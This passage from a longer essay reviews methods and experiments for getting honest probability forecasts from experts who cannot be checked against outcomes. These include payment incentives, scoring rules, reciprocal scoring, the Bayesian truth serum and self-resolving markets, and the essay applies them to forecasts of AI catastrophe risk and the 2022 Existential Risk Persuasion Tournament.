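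In 2008, Prior and colleagues also told some people, without paying them, that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 among those who were paid and 3.4 among those who read the appeal. A questioner who can't pay can therefore at least ask for accuracy. But these respondents had no public reputation at stake, and an appeal may reduce bias less in experts who expect their answers to appear in a newspaper.

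Adding President Bush's name to the questions appeared to halve the effect of the incentives, although the difference could easily have been due to chance. Anyone questioning AI experts should probably leave out the names of AI companies and famous pessimists. Payment and appeals changed the answers of people who knew a lot about politics, but not of those who knew little. Without incentives, the well-informed were the more biased group. This fits the idea that they knew the unflattering answer but were reluctant to give it, and AI experts are more like them than like the uninformed.

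The political scientist John Bullock and three colleagues published a similar study the same year, with one experiment in a large 2008 election survey and another on people recruited online in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers in these experiments reduced the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In the 2012 experiment, Bullock's team also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. Apparently, some respondents had been giving a partisan answer when they didn't know the correct one.

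### What the remaining gap means

Researchers disagree about how to interpret both the part of the gap that payment removes and the part that remains. Prior and colleagues allow that their incentives may have worked in two ways. Some people may have stopped giving answers they knew to be wrong. Others may not have known the answer and assumed the economy was doing badly because the other party was in power, until the payment made them think harder. Only the first group was inflating in the sense used here. A worried expert who goes from 20% to 5% when paid may likewise have stopped inflating, or may have considered the question properly for the first time.

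*Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reviews the research and concludes that partisan differences in survey answers often don't reflect sincere, considered beliefs, but that their cause is hard to determine. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) is more sceptical and finds limited and ambiguous evidence that people answer insincerely.

The gap that remains after payment is just as hard to interpret. Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-seeking Behavior*, found that paying people for correct answers reduced the partisan divide by about a third, and they attribute the rest to sincere motivated reasoning. They may be right, but under the audience model, payment shrinks inflation without removing it, so some of the remaining gap could reflect loyalty that a few dollars did not outweigh.

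Researchers could randomly vary the payment to test whether the remaining gap is inflation or belief. If the gap keeps shrinking as the payment grows, the smaller payments had left some inflation in place. If it levels off, the rest is more likely to be belief. In two surveys by Prior and colleagues, bias fell by 4.8 points when they paid $1 and by 6.1 when they paid $2, but the surveys used different questions and the estimates are too imprecise to compare.

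The questions in all these experiments were about facts that someone could already have looked up. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) come closer to the problem of expert forecasts in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, where they asked Americans to predict inflation over the coming year. They surveyed about 1,000 people in September 2024, under President Joe Biden, and about the same number in March 2025, under President Donald Trump. Some would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 if their forecasts were accurate.

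Among people who were not paid for accuracy, the party with the higher average forecast switched when the presidency changed parties. Democrats' average rose from 1.72% to 11.62%, and Republicans' fell from 6.02% to −2.12%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the two parties' distributions of forecasts by about 70%. The preliminary paper concludes that most of the disagreement was cheap talk, meaning answers that people gave because they lost no money by being wrong. But the paid forecasts were also closer to those of professionals, so some people may have just taken more care when paid.

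The experiment is encouraging for questioners who can offer only delayed rewards, since people responded to money they would not receive for a year. Rholes and Wabitsch set the payments by assuming that people value money a year away at 80% of its face value. At that rate, a three-year wait roughly halves the value of a payment. In the audience model, an expert who would state 20% if paid immediately would state about 34% if paid after three years.

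Dolan (2025) describes a counterexample from the same political transition. The political scientist Matthew Graham paid people for correct predictions after Trump's return to office and found no evidence that partisans had been exaggerating their views of the economy. People can sincerely expect a president they support to do well, and payment shouldn't change that expectation.

### When payment distorts the answer

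Even a correctly designed payment can lead people to report probabilities they don't believe. The Brier derivation assumes that a person values each extra dollar equally, but most people dislike risk, and an honest answer about a rare event is risky. Someone who says 5% keeps almost the whole $100 if nothing happens and less than $10 if the event occurs. They may prefer to give a higher answer, which pays slightly less if nothing happens but more if the event occurs.

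The effect can be large. Suppose a person believes an event has a 5% chance of happening and has no other money at stake. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment, so that $100 is worth only twice as much to them as $25, they do best by stating about 10.5%, more than twice their belief. A questioner who didn't know this might mistake their caution about the payment for worry about the event.

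Economists tried to keep risk aversion from distorting stated probabilities by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, a person who states a probability q wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Since there is only one prize, anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning it should state their actual belief, however much they dislike risk.

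Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their true beliefs when a payment rule rewards accuracy. They told students the chance that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, for example 2 in 10, and then asked them to state that chance. The answer was on the screen, so the researchers could count any other number as a false report, which they could not do if they were asking about a private belief. All the students learned that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize, but only some also saw exactly how each answer would affect that chance.

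Explaining the incentives made students less honest. Those who saw the details gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. When the true chance wasn't 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. Students who saw the details tended to shift their false reports toward 50%.

The details show why this was tempting. If the chance of red is 20%, a student who reports 20% wins 36% of the time when the urn is red and 96% of the time when it is blue. A student who reports 30% wins 51% and 91% of the time. Reporting 30% therefore lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises the chance of winning when the urn is red by 15 points. When Danz and colleagues gave students a calculator for the overall chance, false reports for these questions fell to 39.8%, still about twice the rate among students who had never seen the details.

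The distortion can overturn a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women about their performance, which helped explain why more men chose to compete. The pattern appeared again when participants knew only that honesty paid best, but the gender gap in confidence disappeared when they saw the exact incentives. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a later paper by the same researchers, reviews other experiments and concludes that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage honest answers in practice.

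Both invented experts gave answers below 50%, so a pull toward 50% would raise them. If payment moves the dismissive expert from 0.1% to 4%, the expert may have stopped understating the risk or may be insuring against an unlikely loss. A fall in the worried expert's answer from 20% to 6% is much better evidence of inflation, because it goes against that pull.

Danz and colleagues' results suggest telling experts that honesty pays best and giving the payment formula only to those who ask. One of the 60 students who didn't see the details asked for them afterwards. AI researchers would probably be more curious, and many could work out the incentives for themselves.

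### Prizes for the best forecaster

Most forecasting competitions give a prize or a title to whoever scores best, rather than paying everyone according to their score. This changes the incentives even if the scoring rule is proper. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe.

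Suppose an expert believes the chance of the power cut is 5% and expects a single rival to say 3%. The expert would win with an honest 5% only if the power cut happens, but would win with 2% if it doesn't, which the expert thinks is 95% likely. If the rival reasons the same way, both will report probabilities close to 0%.

In a crowded contest, a forecaster can improve their chance of winning by reporting a higher probability than everyone else. Suppose 40 people all believe an event has a 5% chance of occurring. If they all report 0% and the organiser breaks ties at random, each has a 2.5% chance of winning. One who switches to any higher number will win alone if the event occurs, and so has a 5% chance. If several people switch, the one with the highest number wins when the event occurs, which gives them a reason to report 100%. The same contest can therefore lead people who share a belief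 to report probabilities near opposite ends of the scale.

Some competitors in real forecasting contests choose their entries strategically. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict college basketball results, and Witkowski and colleagues quote his account of the method. He modelled each team's chance of winning and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

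Exaggeration need not ruin the forecasts for someone who wants only the group's average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts, though they add that better ways of combining forecasts can make good use of honest answers. But a contest is a bad way to detect inflated confidence, because it gives people a new reason to inflate.

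Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their repair is to hold a lottery in which better forecasts earn a better chance. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The score can be 1 minus the Brier penalty. Forecasters can't affect each other's scores, so each has the best chance of winning by stating what they believe.

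For rare events, though, the incentive to be honest is tiny. Suppose someone who believes an event has a 5% chance competes against a single rival who states 0.1%. Answering honestly gives them a 50.12% chance of winning, while copying the rival gives them 50%, so honesty raises their chance by about 1 in 800. Stating 20% would lower their chance to about 49%. With more forecasters, these differences are even smaller. The lottery also requires a score with fixed upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic rule, which punishes the dismissive expert more.

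The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. To reduce this problem, Witkowski and colleagues propose running a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. But the method is guaranteed to give forecasters a reason to be honest only if they think that learning the answer to one question wouldn't change their forecasts for the others. Questions about AI rarely meet that condition, because faster progress than expected would change the answers to many of them.

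### Payments that depend on extinction

Suppose a questioner offers experts a Brier payment for s, their stated probability of human extinction by 2100. An expert can spend the money only if humanity survives, in which case the penalty is s². The penalty for stating too low a probability doesn't matter to the expert, because it would apply only if humanity went extinct. An expert who believes the probability is b therefore expects a penalty of (1 − b)s², which is lowest at s = 0, so someone who believes 1% and someone who believes 50% would both do best by stating 0%.

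Paying in advance doesn't help. If the questioner gives the expert $100 today and asks them to return the penalty in 2100, the expert will owe it only if humanity survives, so the most profitable answer is still a 0% chance of extinction.

If an audience also rewards high numbers, the expert will state a / (2λ(1 − b)), up to a maximum of 100%. With a at 0.3λ, as before, the answers compare as follows:

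| Private belief | Stated for an ordinary event | Stated for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 15.2% |
| 5% | 20% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 35% | 18.8% |

A reader could still tell from inflated answers about an ordinary event who was more worried, and by how much. When the event is extinction, however, a twentyfold difference in belief changes the stated probability by less than four percentage points, and almost all of that probability comes from the audience's reward.

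Most forecasters would survive a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so they could still be paid for predicting it accurately. But the payment encourages honesty only if they expect that someone will still be keeping score and that the money will still buy something. An expert who doubts either has a reason to state too low a probability. Nobody could be paid after extinction, so a questioner who wants to reward honest answers about it has to score them against something other than the outcome.

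## Scoring answers when the outcome cannot be checked

An organiser who can't wait for the outcome can score an expert's answer against other people's answers and pay the expert within days. But experts may then learn to match each other rather than say what they believe.

In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described a game in which two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if their labels matched. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 scoring methods, notes that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but doubts that the partner will does better to type "lynx". Similarly, an expert scored on agreement who believes a probability is 5% but expects a partner to say 20% does better to say 20%.

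### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. The members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and submit individual forecasts.
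3. The organiser finds the median forecast of each team.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median.

Scoring answers against another team's median also helps distinguish small probabilities, which the Brier score barely does. The median is itself a probability, so the organiser can measure each answer's distance from it in log-odds. If the median is 5%, the squared distance is about 2.4 for an answer of 20% and 15.7 for an answer of 0.1%.

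Forecasters can't see the other team's median, but they know its members are skilled and studying the same evidence, so their best guess at that median is often their own careful conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers can be just as stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a large prize only if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is 0, a quick internet search turns up 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three agree on any one of these numbers, nobody gains by switching alone, so economists call each of these outcomes an equilibrium.

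Now suppose Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work. The only way to match her is to do it too, so everyone says 500 million. This works even if they don't know which rival does the work, but it requires them to believe that anyone who does it will reach the same answer.

The ground rules are meant to make the other equilibria unattractive:

| Temptation | Ground rule |
|---|---|
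| Guess without doing the work | Require visible contributions to team discussions, and give prizes for the best explanations |
| Agree on a number with a friend on the other team | Keep team membership secret, monitor the discussions and use more than two teams |
| Ignore evidence the other team may not have | Use large teams whose members share what they find |
| Allow for a bias in the other team | Recruit people with a record of accuracy |

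Karger and colleagues illustrate the sharing of evidence with an article in a little-known language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is less reassuring for AI, where some evidence is unpublished. If a researcher has seen an unreleased model and nobody on the other team works at the same company, the other team will lack that evidence, and the researcher will earn more by ignoring it.

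The rule about bias matters most for inflated confidence. In their 2022 proposal for tournaments on threats to humanity's survival, Karger and colleagues say that reciprocal scoring works only if each team assumes the other is playing "a purely epistemic game", in which everyone's only aim is to find the truth. Few people would assume that about a team of well-known campaigners or sceptics.

### Two experiments

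In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, and 1,284 people remained after exclusions. One group could win $100 for forecasts close to the actual outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, a random draw decided who won.

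The table shows each group's median error on two measures, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Error of best guesses | Error across the whole range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters themselves | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

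People under reciprocal scoring, who were scored on how well they matched superforecasters, were clearly more accurate than people who were not scored. Their best guesses were about as accurate as those of people scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), though their forecasts of the whole range were somewhat less accurate (p = 0.03). Participants seem to have treated the two tasks as nearly the same. For COVID-19 deaths in India on 30 June, the median forecast was 2,464 among people trying to match the superforecasters and 2,406 among people trying to match the outcome. The superforecasters' own median was 1,565.

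This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It is much weaker evidence about inflation, since few people's reputations depend on their forecasts of the temperature in Sydney. Everyone in the experiment predicted a fixed panel, whose members were competing to match the real outcomes, so, as Lehmann points out, it didn't test two teams predicting each other. A panel forecasting human extinction would have no real outcomes to match.

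The other experiment came closer to the full method. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate. Nobody can check most of those answers, because the government didn't adopt the policies as described. The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020.

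The forecasters' estimates of deaths with no change in policy could be checked. They expected about 280,000 deaths in 2020 and 110,000 in 2021, but the country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. So forecasters can agree about which policies work best and still greatly misjudge the size of the problem. Karger and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 proposal that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions".

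In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said that they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said that they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. That difference is small, but these forecasters were chosen for their accuracy and had no known position to defend on the question.

### The Bayesian truth serum

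Drazen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. It asks each person to choose an answer and then to predict what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(x/y)

Here x is the share of people who gave the answer, and y is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The full version also rewards accurate predictions by adding the sum of x ln(p/x) over all the answers, where p is the share the person predicted for each answer. This sum is zero when every prediction is exactly right and negative otherwise.

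Suppose a questioner asks a panel whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 10%. The panel predicts that 55% will answer "above 10%", but only 40% do. That answer scores ln(0.40/0.55), or about −0.32, and the other answer scores ln(0.60/0.45), or about +0.29.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain why this should encourage honesty, using the example of people who exaggerate deductions on their tax returns. These people treat their own behaviour as evidence about everyone else, so they think the habit is more common than other people think it is. They expect the group to underestimate how common it is, and therefore expect the truthful answer, "yes", to score well.

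The same reasoning applies to a panel member who sincerely believes the risk is above 10% and thinks half the panel agrees. This member expects the other half to predict that only 30% will say "above 10%". The geometric mean of 50% and 30% is about 39%, so the honest answer has an expected score of about ln(0.50/0.39), or +0.25. For the dishonest answer, the predictions would be 50% and 70%, giving an expected score of about −0.17.

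The person in the example above would have answered honestly and still scored −0.32, because fewer people agreed with them than they expected. A low score is therefore not a sign of inflation. Weaver and Prelec compare it to a wrong exam answer, which doesn't mean the student intended to get it wrong.

The guarantee that honest answers score best depends on strong assumptions. Everyone must start from the same prior belief about how opinions are distributed and update it rationally on their own opinion. The group must be large enough that no one person affects the share giving each answer. Above all, each person must expect everyone else to answer honestly. Weaver and Prelec doubt that a real survey would meet all these conditions, and note that people who give the same answer often make quite different predictions.

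The method also requires a short list of answers, so it could miss the dismissive expert's move from 5% to 0.1%, as could the wide bands in the Harvard survey.

### Has the serum made people more honest?

Weaver and Prelec tested the Bayesian truth serum by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so any claim to recognise them had to be false. In the groups scored with the serum, the best-scoring third won $25 each, while in the control groups a random third did. Some people in both conditions also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

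Without the serum, the ten-cent payment led people to claim more items, both real and invented. People scored with the serum claimed about as many real items as the control group but fewer invented ones, even when they earned ten cents for each invented item they claimed. This is encouraging because the payment is a rough stand-in for an audience that rewards a particular answer.

A later experiment, which Lehmann summarises, asked people how much of their earnings they would donate. Those who had to pay gave 44%. Those answering hypothetically said 77%, but only 47% when their answers were scored with the Bayesian truth serum.

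It is less clear that the formula causes these effects. In most of these studies, the researchers told people that honest answers would score best but didn't explain how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" because it works only if people believe the claim, and would work as well if the researchers never calculated a score. Morgan Frank and colleagues paid people extra for reporting heads or high dice rolls. Telling them about the serum reduced cheating, but showing them their scores as they went along made little further difference.

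There is some evidence for the formula itself. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people saw their scores after each question without being told that honesty was rewarded, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. But a study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee suggests that the serum may have less effect on experienced participants. They asked students to vote on a donation to a public cause. In a real vote, 40% were in favour. In a hypothetical vote, 81% were in favour without the serum and 66% with it. The improvement came only from women and from people who had not taken part in such experiments before.

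Scoring people by comparing their answers can make them less honest. Peer prediction methods pay people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. When Alice Gao and colleagues had people play a simple version repeatedly, the players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. People paid a flat fee told the truth more often.

The serum has had one trial with experts making long-range forecasts, and it performed badly. Zhou and colleagues asked them about future energy prices. Forecasts that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, scored well, but forecasts in between had a negative score. These scores would have given an expert little to learn from and a reason to distrust the scoring.

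Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on methods of this kind in science, policy or business, which seems right for the serum. If experts care only about their expected score, a questioner using a proper scoring rule can truthfully tell them that answering honestly will maximize it. Under the serum, this is true only if everyone else is honest, and AI researchers are likely to look up the theorem and notice that condition.

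### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

A prediction market usually pays traders when the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that never needs the outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast there is a small chance that the market closes. The organiser then treats the final forecast as the truth and pays people according to how much they improved on the forecast just before theirs.

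If the previous forecast was q, yours is s, and the final one is r, your payment is proportional to

r ln(s/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q))

The last few people receive a flat fee instead, because they might otherwise profit by misleading whoever comes next. Everyone else is followed by several people with their own evidence, so one misleading forecast should have little influence on the final one. To score 20 people on average and pay a flat fee to five, the organiser would give the market a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each forecast.

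Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if people share a prior, reason perfectly, and each have some independent evidence about the outcome. They also show that if everyone repeats the same number, nobody earns anything, because nobody has improved on the previous forecast. This is an advantage over simply rewarding agreement.

They call for experiments to test the design. The two experiments that Lehmann reviews are older and used simpler markets that paid out based on their own prices. In 2020 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij found that such a market was as accurate as an ordinary one at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but many participants failed the comprehension check and may not have known which kind of market they were in. In an earlier study with 78 people, Christian Slamka and colleagues found that these markets did slightly worse than ordinary ones,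 and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market for evaluating language models, in which traders submit evidence and a language model judge uses it to settle the market. This method could help with questions about what an AI system can do, but traders have far less direct evidence about whether AI will eventually kill everyone.

### When the whole group inflates

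All these methods work poorly when a group shares an inflated norm. Suppose everyone on a panel privately believes the probability is 5% but states 20% because that is what serious people in their field say. Under reciprocal scoring, a panelist who correctly predicts the other team's median will say 20% and collect the full prize, while one who honestly says 5% will lose money.

The self-resolving market has the same problem. Suppose the previous forecast was 10% and an expert honestly says 5%. If the market closes at 5%, the expert's score is about +0.017. If later traders follow the norm and the market closes at 20%, the score is about −0.095.

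A bigger prize doesn't help. The model of audience rewards used earlier for resolvable questions shows why. Suppose an expert who believes b chooses a stated probability s to maximise

a·s − λ(s − b)² − π(s − m)²

As before, a is the audience's reward for a higher number. Here λ is how much the expert minds misreporting, π is the size of the reciprocal-scoring prize, and m is the other team's median. The best choice is

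s = (λb + πm + a/2)/(λ + π)

If members of the other team have the same belief and audience, they will reason the same way, so m equals s. The equation then simplifies to s = b + a/(2λ), the same formula as without a prize. Experts who would state 20% without a prize will still state 20% with one, whether it is $10 or $10,000.

The prize can also move an honest newcomer's answer toward everyone else's, even if the newcomer doesn't care about the audience. If everyone else states 20% and the newcomer believes 5%, the newcomer says 12.5% when π equals λ and 18.5% when π is nine times λ.

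The truth serum does a little better, because it at least doesn't reward people for conforming. If 90% of a panel says "above 10%" and everyone predicted 90%, both answers score zero. If 20% give the other answer when the panel expected only 10% to, they each score ln(0.20/0.10), or +0.69. But they get this score only because their colleagues underestimated how many people would answer honestly, and someone deciding whether to dissent can't count on that.

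### Groups with different loyalties

An obvious remedy is to have the worried and dismissive camps predict each other's answers, since they don't share a norm. In the model, both camps believe 5%, but without a prize, rewards from their audiences would lead the worried camp to state 20% and the dismissive camp to state 0.1%.

| Prize | Worried camp states | Dismissive camp states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0.1% |
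| π equal to λ | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| π nine times λ | 10.6% | 9.5% |

The two camps agree on about 10%, twice what either believes. The prize rewards them for compromising, and the number they settle on depends on which audience applies more pressure. An official who saw two hostile camps agree on 10% would be strongly but wrongly persuaded.

The median answer of a neutral panel is a better target. If that median is 5% and π is nine times λ, the worried expert's answer falls from 20% to 6.5%. The organiser has to find panel members who know the subject and have no position to defend, and the experts have to expect the panel to reach roughly the right answer. An expert who believes 20% but expects the panel to say 1% has a reason to report a lower number.

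Researchers can also tie the unverifiable answer to a question that will resolve. In choice-matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, people answer both kinds of question. Part of their payment depends on their own accuracy on the resolvable question, and part on how well others who gave the same unverifiable answer did on it. In Lehmann's example, a sceptic who pretends to expect a lot of fusion energy by 2100 will be paid partly on the scores of enthusiasts, who probably overestimate the chance of a fusion milestone by 2030.

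An expert who believes 5% and says "above 10%" would likewise share in the scores of people whose short-range forecasts the expert thinks are too high. This could discourage a lone exaggerator, but not a whole camp of them. If everyone else who says "above 10%" also believes 5%, their short-range forecasts will be sensible, and joining them won't hurt the expert's score.

### Asking about colleagues

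A questioner can also stop trying to get everything from one number. An expert can give their own estimate, predict what colleagues will state, and say what they think those colleagues privately believe. Here is how a member of the worried camp might answer:

| | Own estimate | What colleagues will state | What colleagues believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes 20% and thinks colleagues do too | 20% | 20% | 20% |
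| Believes 5% and defends the public number | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Believes 5% and answers candidly | 5% | 20% | 6% |

People may find it easier to admit that their colleagues exaggerate than that they themselves do. Asking experts whether their colleagues exaggerate works best when the question is about their own camp, since people readily accuse the other side. The answer can't settle whether the expert's own stated probability is sincere, because someone who sincerely believes 20% may still think their colleagues are just following the crowd.

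Leslie John and colleagues used a similar set of questions in 2012 to study misconduct among psychologists. They asked people whether they had engaged in various questionable practices, what share of their peers had, and how many of those peers would admit it. If 20% admit to a practice and respondents expect half of those who did it to admit it, the true figure may be nearer 40%. Lehmann objects that John and colleagues also told some participants that the truth serum rewarded honest answers. Honest answers are guaranteed to be rewarded only if everyone is honest, and the researchers' question about admissions was based on the assumption that some people wouldn't be.

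Nobody can score a guess about private beliefs, but an organiser can randomly assign members of a camp to answer either anonymously or under their names, then pay experts for accurately predicting each group's median answer. A worried expert who predicts 20% for the named group and 7% for the anonymous one expects colleagues to give higher probabilities when their names are attached.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested reciprocal scoring on a large scale, with questions about AI risk. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, forecasters answering questions about the years after 2030 gave their own estimates and also predicted those of the specialists and the superforecasters. Their scores depended on the predictions, so they could win without changing their own estimates. People who predicted others' estimates well tended to give lower estimates of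 the risk, but Hadshar warns that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

The tournament therefore combined two of the safeguards. It included groups with different outlooks and asked participants separately about their own views and other people's. Nobody appears to have applied the truth serum or self-resolving markets to AI risk, or to have asked experts what their colleagues privately believe about it.

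## Comparing an expert's long-range and short-range forecasts

An expert who exaggerates may be embarrassed within months if the forecast is about next year, but probably never if it is about 2100. If fear of being proved wrong restrains experts, they should inflate their probabilities only slightly on questions that resolve soon, and more on questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes. The audience-reward model predicts the same pattern, provided audiences care as much about distant forecasts as about near ones.

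A questioner can test for inflated confidence by asking an expert for both short-range and long-range forecasts. An expert's number will usually rise with the horizon, so the questioner has to compare it with those of other informed people at each horizon. Suppose a neutral panel gives a 40% chance that an AI system will pass a certain hacking test by the end of next year, and a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. A worried expert says 42% and 20%, and a dismissive expert says 38% and 0.1%. Both experts are close to the panel on the hacking test but far from it on the catastrophe. Inflated confidence would produce this pattern, but so would sincere disagreement about the later part of the century.

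### The tournament of 2022

The best data for this comparison come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. According to the tournament's main report, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of posts by the Forecasting Research Institute, instead lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

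The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, whose members debated and revised again.
4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts and made final changes.

Everyone estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Each person also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions about topics such as the cost of the most expensive AI training run. The institute spent about six months writing definitions, and its definition of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was about three pages long.

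In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger explained that participants were rewarded differently for short-range and long-range questions. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to pay people in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For long-range questions, they used reciprocal scoring, so people were not paid for their own estimates. Participants could also win cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful.

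The final median estimates for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | Almost the same |

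For a single cause such as AI, the expert figure comes from specialists in that subject. The last row shows that experts don't give higher numbers for everything. The two groups agreed about large asteroids, whose impact rate scientists can estimate from past impacts. But we can't infer from this agreement whether anyone inflated the other numbers, because a good historical record would discourage both exaggerators and honest pessimists from giving higher ones.

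Discussion changed few minds, with a partial exception on the risk of extinction caused by AI by 2100. The median forecast among AI experts fell from 6% in the first, private round to 3% by the end, and the median among superforecasters fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger told Rodriguez that he wouldn't put much weight on this change, because people in the same discussions don't make independent forecasts and because news about AI safety may also have affected the experts.

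Still, the AI experts' numbers fell after the private stage, when they should have risen if the experts had wanted to look worried in front of one another. By the end, though, the audience included superforecasters, who may have led the experts to lower their numbers. The organisers could have learned more by randomly assigning some experts straight to mixed teams and keeping others in groups of experts only.

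### What the most worried forecasters did

In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not extreme short-range ones. These people also overestimated the long-range AI-risk forecasts of others.

Karger and colleagues think the participants reasoned imperfectly and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, as "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". They don't conclude that anyone deliberately misstated a belief. If this explanation is right, the worried forecasters believed the high probabilities they gave, so those numbers were biased but not inflated.

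Comparing long-range and short-range forecasts can't distinguish this kind of bias from inflation, because both should grow when nobody will check the answer. Having the expert answer anonymously might distinguish them, since only inflation should then shrink.

The second finding is some evidence that the experts were sincere. Accurate predictions of other people's forecasts earned a reward, so experts had a reason not to guess too high. People who believe the probability is 20% tend to assume that others are worried too. An expert who believed 5% but stated 20% would have had less reason to overestimate other people's forecasts, unless the expert thought that they were exaggerating too.

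The abstract of the 2025 paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Karger gives a rough idea of their size in the interview. The institute compared the third of participants who gave the highest estimates of AI risk with the third who gave the lowest, and found hardly any short-range questions on which the two groups' medians were very different.

The way the institute sorted people limits what this comparison can show. If a teacher sorts a class by height, the tallest third will have extreme heights and fairly ordinary exam marks, even if nobody exaggerated their height. Similarly, people chosen for their high long-range estimates were bound to stand out on those estimates. The real finding is that their short-range forecasts were similar to everyone else's. A researcher could avoid this problem by sorting experts according to what they had published before the tournament.

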